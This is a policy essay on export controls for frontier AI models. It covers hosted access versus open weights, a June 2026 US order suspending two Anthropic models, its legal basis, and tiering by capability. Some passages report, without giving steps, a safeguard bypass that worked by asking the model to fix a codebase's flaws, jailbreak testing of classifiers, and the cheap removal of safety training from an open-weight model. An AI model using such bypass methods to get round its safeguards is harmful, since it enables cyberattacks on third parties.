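# Keeping the option to withhold frontier AI models from export

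## What it means to withhold an AI model from export

An AI model is a computer program that learns patterns from large amounts of data and uses them to write text, produce software, analyse images or carry out longer tasks. A few companies, most of them American, make the most capable models and sell access to them around the world. A government with such companies on its territory has to decide on what terms foreigners may buy that access, as governments have long done for other products.

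A government can let its AI companies sell their models abroad without restriction, keep the best models at home or among a few close allies, or allow sales while keeping the power to stop them later. That power is the option to withhold, and it exists even if the government never uses it. The option is possible because customers can use an AI model without possessing it.

### Models that stay on the seller's servers

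A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Claude Fable 5, which the American company Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, was a frontier model that month. A model loses this status as stronger ones appear.

Training an AI model produces its weights, the numerical parameters that represent how strongly the nodes of its neural network connect to one another (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B has about 70 billion of them. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without anything more from the company that made it.

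Most makers of frontier models keep the weights to themselves and sell hosted access. The customer sends a request over the internet, the model runs on the provider's servers, and only the answer travels back. A designer who makes pictures in Midjourney's app has hosted access, and so does a bank whose own software sends requests to Anthropic's Claude. (Bengio and colleagues count these as separate levels of access. For export purposes the difference hardly matters, since the weights stay put in both cases.)

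An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is an example. "Open source" normally implies more than downloadable weights, though people often use the term for open-weight models. Meta's Llama models, for instance, have downloadable weights but come with restrictive licence conditions and without their training code.

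### What a seller can take back

The option to withhold a model depends on keeping its weights private, because a provider can end hosted access at any time but nobody can recall weights once they are public. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what the host of a model can still do after release: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalous activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer has none of these powers over a downloaded copy. Hugging Face and GitHub, the main sites that distribute open-weight models, can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think stops many casual users, but this does not affect copies that people have already saved.

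A seller probably could not enforce export conditions by building them into the weights. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing, and a built-in refusal to serve certain countries or armies would presumably be no harder to remove. Watermarks in the weights can help investigators trace a copy to its source, but they do not disable the copy, and a user can defeat them with some effort, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

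There are arrangements in between, such as downloads restricted to vetted researchers. A government can prosecute a vetted recipient who breaks the terms, but it no longer controls the copy. The location of the servers also matters, because access can be securely revoked only while the weights are somewhere the customer's government cannot reach. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) raises the worry that a state hosting American data centres could steal the weights inside or seize the buildings, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956.

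The essay *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (Chicago Policy Review, 2026) contrasts a fighter aircraft, which is largely fixed once delivered, with a hosted model, whose abilities and permitted users the provider can keep changing. That makes hosted AI unusually easy to control for an exported technology. Withdrawing access only stops future use, so customers keep the software and answers they already have. A rival that has trained its own model on the stronger model's outputs (distillation) also keeps that model. Theft of a model's weights would end the option to withhold that model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

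### Holding the option and using it

A government holds the option as long as it could stop foreign access at short notice. It exercises the option when it stops that access, as the United States did in June 2026 by barring all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 18 days. Until then, a foreign customer gets the same product as under free trade but knows the service might stop, and so may buy less or look for another supplier. That loss of trust is the main part of the holding cost, which is what a country loses by keeping the option even if it never uses it.

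The option to withhold applies to each model separately. If a company publishes the weights of this year's model, its government can no longer withhold that model from anyone, but it can still withhold next year's. A government can also withhold only the newest models and allow older or smaller ones to be sold abroad.

Withholding a model from foreigners also differs from withholding it from everyone, which laboratories do by their own choice. *The Shift* (2026), by the security company Recorded Future, reports that Anthropic gave only limited access to a model called Mythos Preview before Fable 5, and presented Fable 5 as the version safe for general users. That kind of restriction reflects a judgement about danger and applies to domestic and foreign customers alike. An export restriction gives domestic users access that foreigners lack, and any national advantage has to come from that difference.

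In practice, an export restriction can also cut off domestic customers. An official told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release altogether, and turned to export controls when that failed. The resulting order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply, so American customers gained no lead from the order.

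### Fast and slow worlds

Whether such a gap is worth having depends on how fast AI develops. If progress is fast, a lead of months brings large and growing advantages, but if it is gradual, market share matters more than being first. Two essays, both published on 10 November 2026, illustrate these expectations.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If AI does the research that improves AI, a small lead can grow, and a few months of exclusive access might be very valuable.

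Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit social transformation more than progress in AI capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*. On this view, a foreign firm that gets a model six months late loses little, because it would have needed years to reorganise around the model anyway, but its relationship with whichever supplier it builds its systems on will last.

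"Slow" here describes AI's effects in the world more than its test scores. Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative and expect dramatic institutional change. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, also says the slow view holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI systems that improve themselves.

The disagreement is partly about what the newest evidence covers. Lifland and colleagues rely most on an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is now making AI progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely confirmed METR's findings but objected to the inference, because METR measured the automation of AI research, and mastery of other fields may require data that nobody can gather quickly. The objection seems fair, and it matters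 for exports because the case for withholding is much stronger if a lead in AI research soon turns into a lead in weapons, medicine and industry. That second step has the least evidence behind it.

### Control, diffusion and leverage

Expectations about speed already divided the American debate over AI exports by late 2024, when Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, described the competing positions. Drawing on dozens of interviews with companies, academics and officials in the United States and in places such as Abu Dhabi, Bangalore and Riyadh, he sorted the positions into strategies of control, diffusion and leverage. He called the groupings crude and noted that policymakers can sometimes combine them.

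Advocates of control want to confine the most advanced AI to a small group of countries. The group would include the United States and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom), and probably allies such as Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. It would exclude India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Advocates would enforce this by requiring export licences for advanced chips, large computing clusters and the weights of frontier models. The position appeals most to national security officials and to analysts who expect dramatic gains in AI soon. Winter-Levy credits its clearest statement to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to give a military advantage comparable perhaps only with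 nuclear weapons. He also thinks each month of lead matters for safety, since developers in a tight race neglect precautions.

Advocates of diffusion want American AI in foreign markets as quickly as possible. Much of their support comes from technology companies and venture capital firms, including Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, and from analysts who expect gradual progress in AI. Some of this support is plainly self-interested, but the argument for diffusion is serious. Switching cloud computing or AI software is expensive, so the first supplier tends to keep its customers. Export controls can also strengthen foreign competitors. American limits on satellite exports may have helped rival space industries grow, and British restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution mainly shrank the market for British firms.

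Advocates of leverage would sell, but on conditions. Some, such as the policy researchers Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe, would ask buyers to accept security and safety rules for AI. Others would bargain for unrelated concessions, such as distance from the Chinese company Huawei or support in United Nations votes. Winter-Levy saw the Biden administration moving in this direction. A seller that misjudges its bargaining power either loses the customer to China by asking too much or gives away a strategic technology for minor favours by asking too little. Bargaining also takes time, and Microsoft repeatedly complained about the long wait for licences for its partnership with the Emirati company G42.

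The cases for control and diffusion differ most clearly in their assumptions about how fast AI will advance and spread. If breakthroughs come abruptly, delaying rivals even briefly may justify withholding a model. If AI spreads over decades, countries that use it across their whole economy gain the advantage, and withholding exports mostly hurts the exporter. Using exports as leverage can make sense in either case, provided the seller has something scarce to offer.

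Leicht (2025), in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, similarly distinguished between military victory, economic victory and a hybrid of the two, and stressed the gap between the best models and their fastest followers. A government that expects very rapid progress may still gain little from withholding a model that others soon match.

The option to withhold draws on all of these positions. A government that holds it sells widely, as advocates of diffusion want, and keeps the weights at home, as advocates of control want. It may also use the threat of stopping sales to bargain. Winter-Levy was writing largely about chips, data centres and weights, which are hard to get back after shipment. The choice between control and diffusion is less stark for hosted access, because a government can sell now and stop later. The Trump administration has at times switched from one position to another.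 Kerry (2026) pointed out in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that it had been promoting exports of American AI when it barred foreigners from Anthropic's models.

### Avoiding a bet on one speed

Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the US government, describe eight possible worlds in their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The worlds depend on three uncertain questions: whether AI progress leads to superintelligence or levels off for a long period, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. If superintelligence is attainable, copying is hard and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten export controls as far as they can be enforced. If progress levels off and copying is easy,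 they see little benefit in secrecy and suggest openly releasing or widely licensing safe versions of key systems. They advise planning for the most likely world, preparing for the most dangerous ones, and asking which policies a government could reverse if it turned out to be wrong.

If the aim is to keep options open, publishing the weights of a frontier model is the worst choice, because no later government can undo it. A government can lift an export ban in a day, but foreign customers who have built on a competitor's product in the meantime may not come back. Selling hosted access while keeping the power to stop lets a government move towards either extreme as it learns how fast AI is advancing. This hedge is imperfect, because customers may distrust the seller if AI advances slowly, and rivals may already have copied the model if it advances quickly. Its value depends on how likely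 each case is and how large the losses would be in each.

Forecasters' record is a reason to hedge. Less than three months before their November update, even the most aggressive of Lifland and colleagues' model-based forecasts gave under a 4% chance to the acceleration they now infer from METR's estimate. Bengio and colleagues consider anything from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration plausible by 2030. But a government that waits for better information has to recognise that progress is fast while it still has something to withhold. Sullivan and Feldman would have the intelligence agencies watch for this by tracking how fast the frontier advances, how quickly others replicate it, and shifts in Chinese investment.

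## Who can withhold a model, and by what means

The US government cannot directly cut off foreign access to a model that a company hosts. It needs either the legal power to order the company to stop serving foreigners or enough influence that the company will do so when asked. The Commerce Department issued such an order in June 2026. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), this was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

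### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards, as the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the version for the general public, had strong filters against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

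At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. The letter immediately required the company to have a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that Lutnick gave the company less than ninety minutes to comply or face criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut both models down for all customers, while its other models kept running.

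The government and Anthropic agree that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way round some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and that the report reached senior officials. They disagree about how dangerous the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. In his account, the government reluctantly used export controls as a last resort against a grave threat, after Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and exposed no capabilities that other public models lacked. It also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence, but it did not address the reported request to withdraw the model.

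The public evidence on the severity of the bypass favours Anthropic. The company later tested a range of its own and competitors' weaker models and found that they could match what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. It also reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check Sacks's claim either, because the government has not published its evidence.

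Two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. He had assessed the "diversion risks", the chance that the model would reach people who should not have it, and found the safeguards adequate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The *Washington Examiner*'s *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that he also kept the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed. Fable 5 stayed blocked. The version with fewer safeguards returned first because the government knew exactly who would be using it.

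The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users around the world the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained an additional filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing, quick reports of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Mythos 5 returned only for a set of American organisations, while talks about the foreign partners continued. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as "a fragile truce".

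### The legal grounds of the letter

The Commerce Department controls exports of products with both civilian and military uses mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. Exporters normally learn from published lists whether they need a licence, but the Bureau can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which immediately requires it to get a licence for certain transactions.

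Before June 2026, Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular Chinese customers that it suspected of weapons work, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains. Nvidia received one in 2025. The Anthropic letter was unusually broad because it applied to every foreigner and to a product that had not been under any export restriction.

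Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Lutnick relied on. The first, a section of the 2018 Act, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation on military intelligence, lets the Bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve the military-intelligence agencies of certain countries, including China and Russia.

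The section on emerging technologies sets out a procedure that involves consultation between agencies and public notice. It is hard to see how Commerce could have completed either for a model released three days earlier. In a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by Representative Sam Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the procedure. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether the department had tested them by the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement withdrawn.

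The military-intelligence ground is stronger. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the risk has some factual basis, given the models' reported abilities in cyberattacks. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and the lawyers know of no precedent for using it against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The government's best answer is probably that a Chinese agency could open an account in a third country, since anyone can reach a hosted model from anywhere. That is a fair point about diversion, but it would also justify worldwide control of nearly any online service with a military use.

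The order reached Anthropic's own staff through the deemed-export rule. Under that rule, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreign colleague in California is treated as if it had sent the technology to the colleague's own country. The rule treats permanent residents like citizens. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, pointed out that such a control could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. If it lasted, it would also make it much harder for American laboratories to hire foreign talent.

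### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Export law applies only if something is exported, and with hosted access the model does not move. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have meant to control: the weights, the dangerous content the model can produce, and any access to the running model.

The weights fit the statute best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would not affect ordinary customers. The content a model produces is a more plausible target. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary for developing, producing or using a controlled item, and a model's instructions for building an attack tool might qualify. That theory supports a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters fail to catch such content, so the factual dispute over the safeguards was also a legal one. A control on access itself would not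 require a finding about the filters, but it has the weakest legal basis.

The main obstacle is the position the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security took in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of hosted software is not an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), this applies only if the foreign user cannot download the software and does not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology in some other way. Ordinary use of a chatbot seems to meet these conditions. Companies have relied on the opinions for years, and the Bureau still had them on its website in June 2026. Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former senior adviser at the department, thought Lutnick's letter was so badly drafted that it might not have restricted chatbot access at all.

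Mayer Brown also points out that a model counts as controlled "technology" only if it is necessary for making or using some other controlled item, and that Lutnick did not identify one. The firm believes Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

The Remote Access Security Act would close the gap by giving Commerce explicit authority over remote access to controlled items. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's page on the *Remote Access Security Act*, and the Senate Banking Committee still had it in August. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both read the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks this authority today. The bill is weak evidence of that, since legislators also pass bills to settle doubts, and courts give unenacted bills little weight. The advisory opinions are better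 evidence. An agency can change its interpretation of a statute, but a court would expect it to explain why, and Lutnick's brief letter contained little explanation.

No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a litigation software startup with employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it had built into its platform, and argued that the order went beyond the 2018 Act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarises the complaint). Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers recounted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic never sued over the order, and HSF Kramer suggests that companies in its position may do better by negotiating.

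The legal doubt probably matters little for an emergency stop of a few weeks, which can be over before a judge rules. But if a government withheld a model for a year, customers and the company would have the time and motive to sue, and under current law they would have a good case.

### The dropped control on weights

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried a narrower measure, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (usually called the diffusion rule). Most of it concerned advanced chips, but it also added AI model weights to the list of controlled items for the first time. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the control covered the unpublished, or closed, weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. A company needed a licence to send such weights abroad.

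The diffusion rule would have preserved the option to withhold models by requiring permission to export their weights, but it left foreign customers free to use American models over the internet. Lutnick's June letter stopped that use. A government needed something like the rule to keep the option open, but the rule did not help it exercise the option, because hosted access transfers no weights. The rule did not cover open-weight models, which could not be recalled anyway.

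The rule also had criteria that a company could read in advance. A developer could tell whether a model exceeded the threshold of 10^26 operations, whereas nobody outside the government knows what about Fable 5 prompted the government to act in June. The threshold is still a crude measure of what a model can do, and it gets cruder each year as training methods improve.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the diffusion rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it, saying it stifled innovation and burdened companies. The formal rescission took another eighteen months, so the classification for model weights was still in the regulations, though unenforced, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

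### Requests backed by a threat

Ten days before that letter, on 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It directs the national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, as Reddy (2026) explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. It also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government their strongest models to review for up to 30 days before release. Trump expressly disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". He had little choice, since the order invokes no statute that would support one, as another Just Security article observes.

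The June letter changed what "voluntary" meant. OpenAI had planned an open launch for its GPT-5.6 models. Instead, on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's partial exemption for Mythos 5, it released them to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had requested this, and OpenAI said it did not want the arrangement to become the long-term default (RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)). About twelve days later the administration cleared a broad release.

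OpenAI's decision involved no licence, letter or published standard, and the limit applied to Americans as well as foreigners. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the first recipients as a small set of American companies. If so, the arrangement was also an informal export restriction for those twelve days. It gave the chosen firms a lead over foreigners, which the order against Anthropic had failed to give anyone.

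The administration finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the result is effectively a licensing regime. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached the same conclusion in June. The Center concedes that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. It objects mainly to the secrecy, which would let a president favour a company or political party when deciding who gets a model early.

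Officials' statements about export controls give that worry some basis. The Pentagon had been in dispute with Anthropic since February over limits on the military use of its models and had designated the company a supply-chain risk. When the June order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as a vindication. In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed when asked that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. According to Michael, as reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic refused in June to pull back a model that the government knew to be vulnerable, and within two hours it was under export controls. Michael is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, where he is responsible for the government's relations with the laboratories.

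Used this way, the power to withhold a model from foreigners becomes a way to discipline the American company that makes it. Phillips-Robins objected in June that export laws are "not a roving license to ban unsafe products". In practice, disciplining a company and guarding a national lead call for different decisions. A government guarding a national lead would restrict the most advanced models, whoever made them, and would try hard to keep them running at home. In June the government instead restricted one company's models, had no reported plans to restrict comparable ones, and accepted a shutdown at home.

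### The position in December 2026

The newest rule covers remote access to advanced chips but not hosted models. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote this interim rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council and put it into force on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power added up across the chips.

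The Bureau's rule controls the shipment of the chips, which is plainly an export, and makes the licence depend on who will use them remotely. The Bureau therefore did not have to decide whether remote use is itself an export. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows the Bureau's old position on remote access without overturning it. This approach does not work for a model on a server in Virginia, because there is no shipment to put conditions on.

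The November rule also rescinded most of the diffusion rule, including the classification for model weights. So the regulations no longer contain any entry written for AI models or their weights, and Commerce has withdrawn the one order it issued. The government is left with the ability to send another letter, on a legal theory that no court has examined, and with the companies' knowledge that it has done so before. The administration can probably stop foreign access to an American frontier model within an afternoon, but it is much less clear whether it could defend the decision six months later.

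### What a usable power needs

Withholding a model for more than a few weeks needs firmer legal authority. Congress could pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would settle whether Commerce may regulate remote use but not which models it should restrict. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could meanwhile use the regulations' existing temporary category for new technologies to publish a control with technical thresholds that developers could check. Anthropic would not oppose the principle, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called days before the June letter for a government power to block unsafe models, with protection against arbitrary decisions. But a statute written to stop dangerous releases to anyone might not cover a safe model that the government wants to withhold to keep a lead.

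The company also has to know who its customers are. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and few online services ask their users for a passport. HSF Kramer noted that in the weeks after the order, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. Even with such data, business customers remain a problem. Legion, for example, is an American company with Canadian staff, and Anthropic may not know which employee sent a request through Legion's software.

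Commerce has handled this more practically with chips. A January 2026 rule, described by the Bureau of Industry and Security, requires buyers of certain chips to screen their remote users. Licence applicants must also list any remote users located in, or with a parent company headquartered in, China, Russia or six other named places. A company's headquarters is far easier to establish than each employee's nationality. A similar rule for models would let some individuals through, but the provider could apply it without shutting out its domestic customers.

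When a product has few users, listing who may use it is easier than listing who may not. Mythos 5 became available again this way after two weeks, through an annex of named organisations whose foreign employees Lutnick also exempted. A public chatbot has too many users for this method.

Blocking access by region avoids the need to check nationality, but the block has to work on every platform that sells the model. Customers can buy Claude from Anthropic or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic could bring Fable 5 back on its own platforms on 1 July but could only promise to restore it on the others as quickly as possible. Users can also disguise their location with cheap software, or buy access through a firm in a permitted country. A regional block would probably keep out most ordinary businesses, which need a reliable and lawful supply, but would do much less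 against an intelligence service. A government therefore has to decide which of the two it is trying to stop, because imperfect checks can be enough to deny a model to a foreign economy, while keeping it from a capable adversary's spies would take much stricter checks on everyone.

Finally, withholding a model works only if its weights stay secret. The November rescission removed the licence requirement written for companies placing a frontier model's weights in a foreign data centre, though general rules on military uses and sanctioned buyers still apply. Laboratories have commercial reasons to guard their weights, but their idea of adequate security may differ from a government's. Some obvious precautions, such as keeping foreign staff away from the weights, would slow the research that keeps American models ahead.

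## Capability tiers: which versions go abroad

A government that can stop foreign access does not have to stop all of it. It can let foreigners buy some models and keep the strongest for selected buyers, which is capability tiering. Sorting countries into tiers is a separate decision. The diffusion rule of January 2025 mostly sorted countries: 18 close allies could buy advanced chips with few limits, most other countries faced caps, and China, Russia and others under arms embargoes got almost nothing. That settles who may buy. Capability tiering settles what each buyer gets, and an export regime for models would need both lists. (China has reportedly discussed tiers for its own models.)

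The June 2026 order created an unplanned capability tier. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shut down, Claude Opus 4.8 became the most capable model Anthropic could sell, abroad or at home.

Lutnick chose which models to restrict by naming products. This is quick, but a list of names doesn't cover new models or competitors' equivalents. Anthropic complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale, could do what had alarmed the government. A lasting scheme needs a general rule for which models to withhold from export, and there are several candidates.

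### Last season's model

Under a delay rule, foreign customers get each model some months after domestic ones. The provider needs only a release date and a way to tell the two groups apart. Foreign customers eventually get the same models, so the value of the delay depends almost entirely on how fast AI is advancing.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has had something close to this treatment. Anthropic promised it Mythos 5 in June but granted access only in September, after months of negotiation over how far the agency could use the model, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026). By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September, but ENISA did not get that version. The US government had lifted its controls by then, but Anthropic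 had said it would widen access to Mythos 5 in consultation with the government, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company's caution or the government's caused the delay.

The delay probably hurt ENISA less than it seems. The agency already had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released a week earlier, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). A delay works only if every comparable supplier observes it, and even then only for a limited time. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected many other AI developers to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. If that is right, a delay of more than a year would mostly hold back what foreigners could already get elsewhere.

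A fixed delay also leaves foreign users more versions behind as releases speed up. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. A six-month delay would have kept Fable 5 from foreign users until 9 December, when Americans already had Fable 5.2.

### Smaller models

AI companies already sell models in several sizes. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Astra is the frontier model for the hardest projects and Sol the efficient one for everyday work. A government could let foreigners buy Sol but not Astra. A regulator could separate the tiers by model size or by training computation, which the diffusion rule used, because both are easy to check and hard to dispute. OpenAI does not publish the size of either model, but a regulator could demand it.

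A model's size is a poor guide to its strength, because smaller models catch up quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines many tests into an overall score called the Intelligence Index. On 29 September, its *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) put the newest version of the smaller Sol model one point behind Astra, at $0.72 per task against $3.26. By 17 November, GPT-6.2 Sol had matched Astra's score at about 15% of its cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A government that withheld Astra but freely allowed exports of Sol would have let a model with the same overall score go abroad within eleven weeks of Astra's release.

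This was a fast case of a general trend. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, halving roughly every three months. Better chips and price competition account for some of that drop, so the model size needed for a given score probably shrinks more slowly than the price. It still shrinks fast enough that a limit on size would need revision several times a year. Toh and Jain would use training computation only as a floor when assigning models to tiers, and would give most weight to tests of dangerous abilities.

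A limit on measured capability does not decay in this way, but somebody has to keep testing models, and the tests go out of date. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the best models could no longer improve, from its index and added tests with private questions so that developers could not train for them. The day before, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) had given Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol the same score, 61. On the revised index Astra scored about 57, about six points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulation that barred exports of any model scoring above 60 would have stopped covering Astra when the index changed.

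An overall score can also obscure differences that matter more for security. Two models with the same average may differ widely in their ability to break into computer networks, so a government worried about hacking would have to test for that ability specifically.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable and Mythos show how a company can make two products from one model. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request to Fable 5 for signs of misuse. If they flag a request as concerning cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or distillation, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that Fable performed as well as Mythos in the rest. Anthropic switches some of the classifiers off for Mythos 5. It can set them separately, and it planned a version for biologists with the biology classifiers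 off and the cybersecurity classifiers on.

A government could use the same switches for exports, with stricter filters for some countries than for others. The foreign customer would keep nearly all of the product, and the company would have only one model to train.

The filters can work well against ordinary misuse. In Anthropic's tests, they stopped Fable from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, though those tests included no attempts to get around the filters. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, and found none, but the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial.

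Dangerous and harmless requests can look the same, which makes them hard to filter. As Anthropic described it, the bypass behind the June order was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Programmers make such requests every day, but an attacker can use the flaws Fable finds to break in. Stricter filters catch more attackers but also more programmers doing ordinary work. For biology, Anthropic erred on the strict side and sent most requests to Opus 4.8.

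These filters also target dangerous uses, which are only part of what a government might want to withhold. Fable 5 does software engineering and financial analysis as well abroad as at home. If AI is advancing fast, the ability most worth withholding is probably AI research, but a filter for that would have to block a lot of ordinary programming. Foreign customers would then pay for Fable but mostly get Opus. The distillation filter comes closest to protecting a lead, because it is meant to stop competitors from copying the model for any purpose.

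### Vetted customers

A provider can also reserve its strongest version for organisations it has checked. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing this way in April 2026, giving Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, all based in the United States and including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations. In June it added about 150 more, from over 15 countries. It picked organisations whose software would be catastrophic to lose, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Selection did not depend on nationality, so a foreign power company could get a model that most American firms could not.

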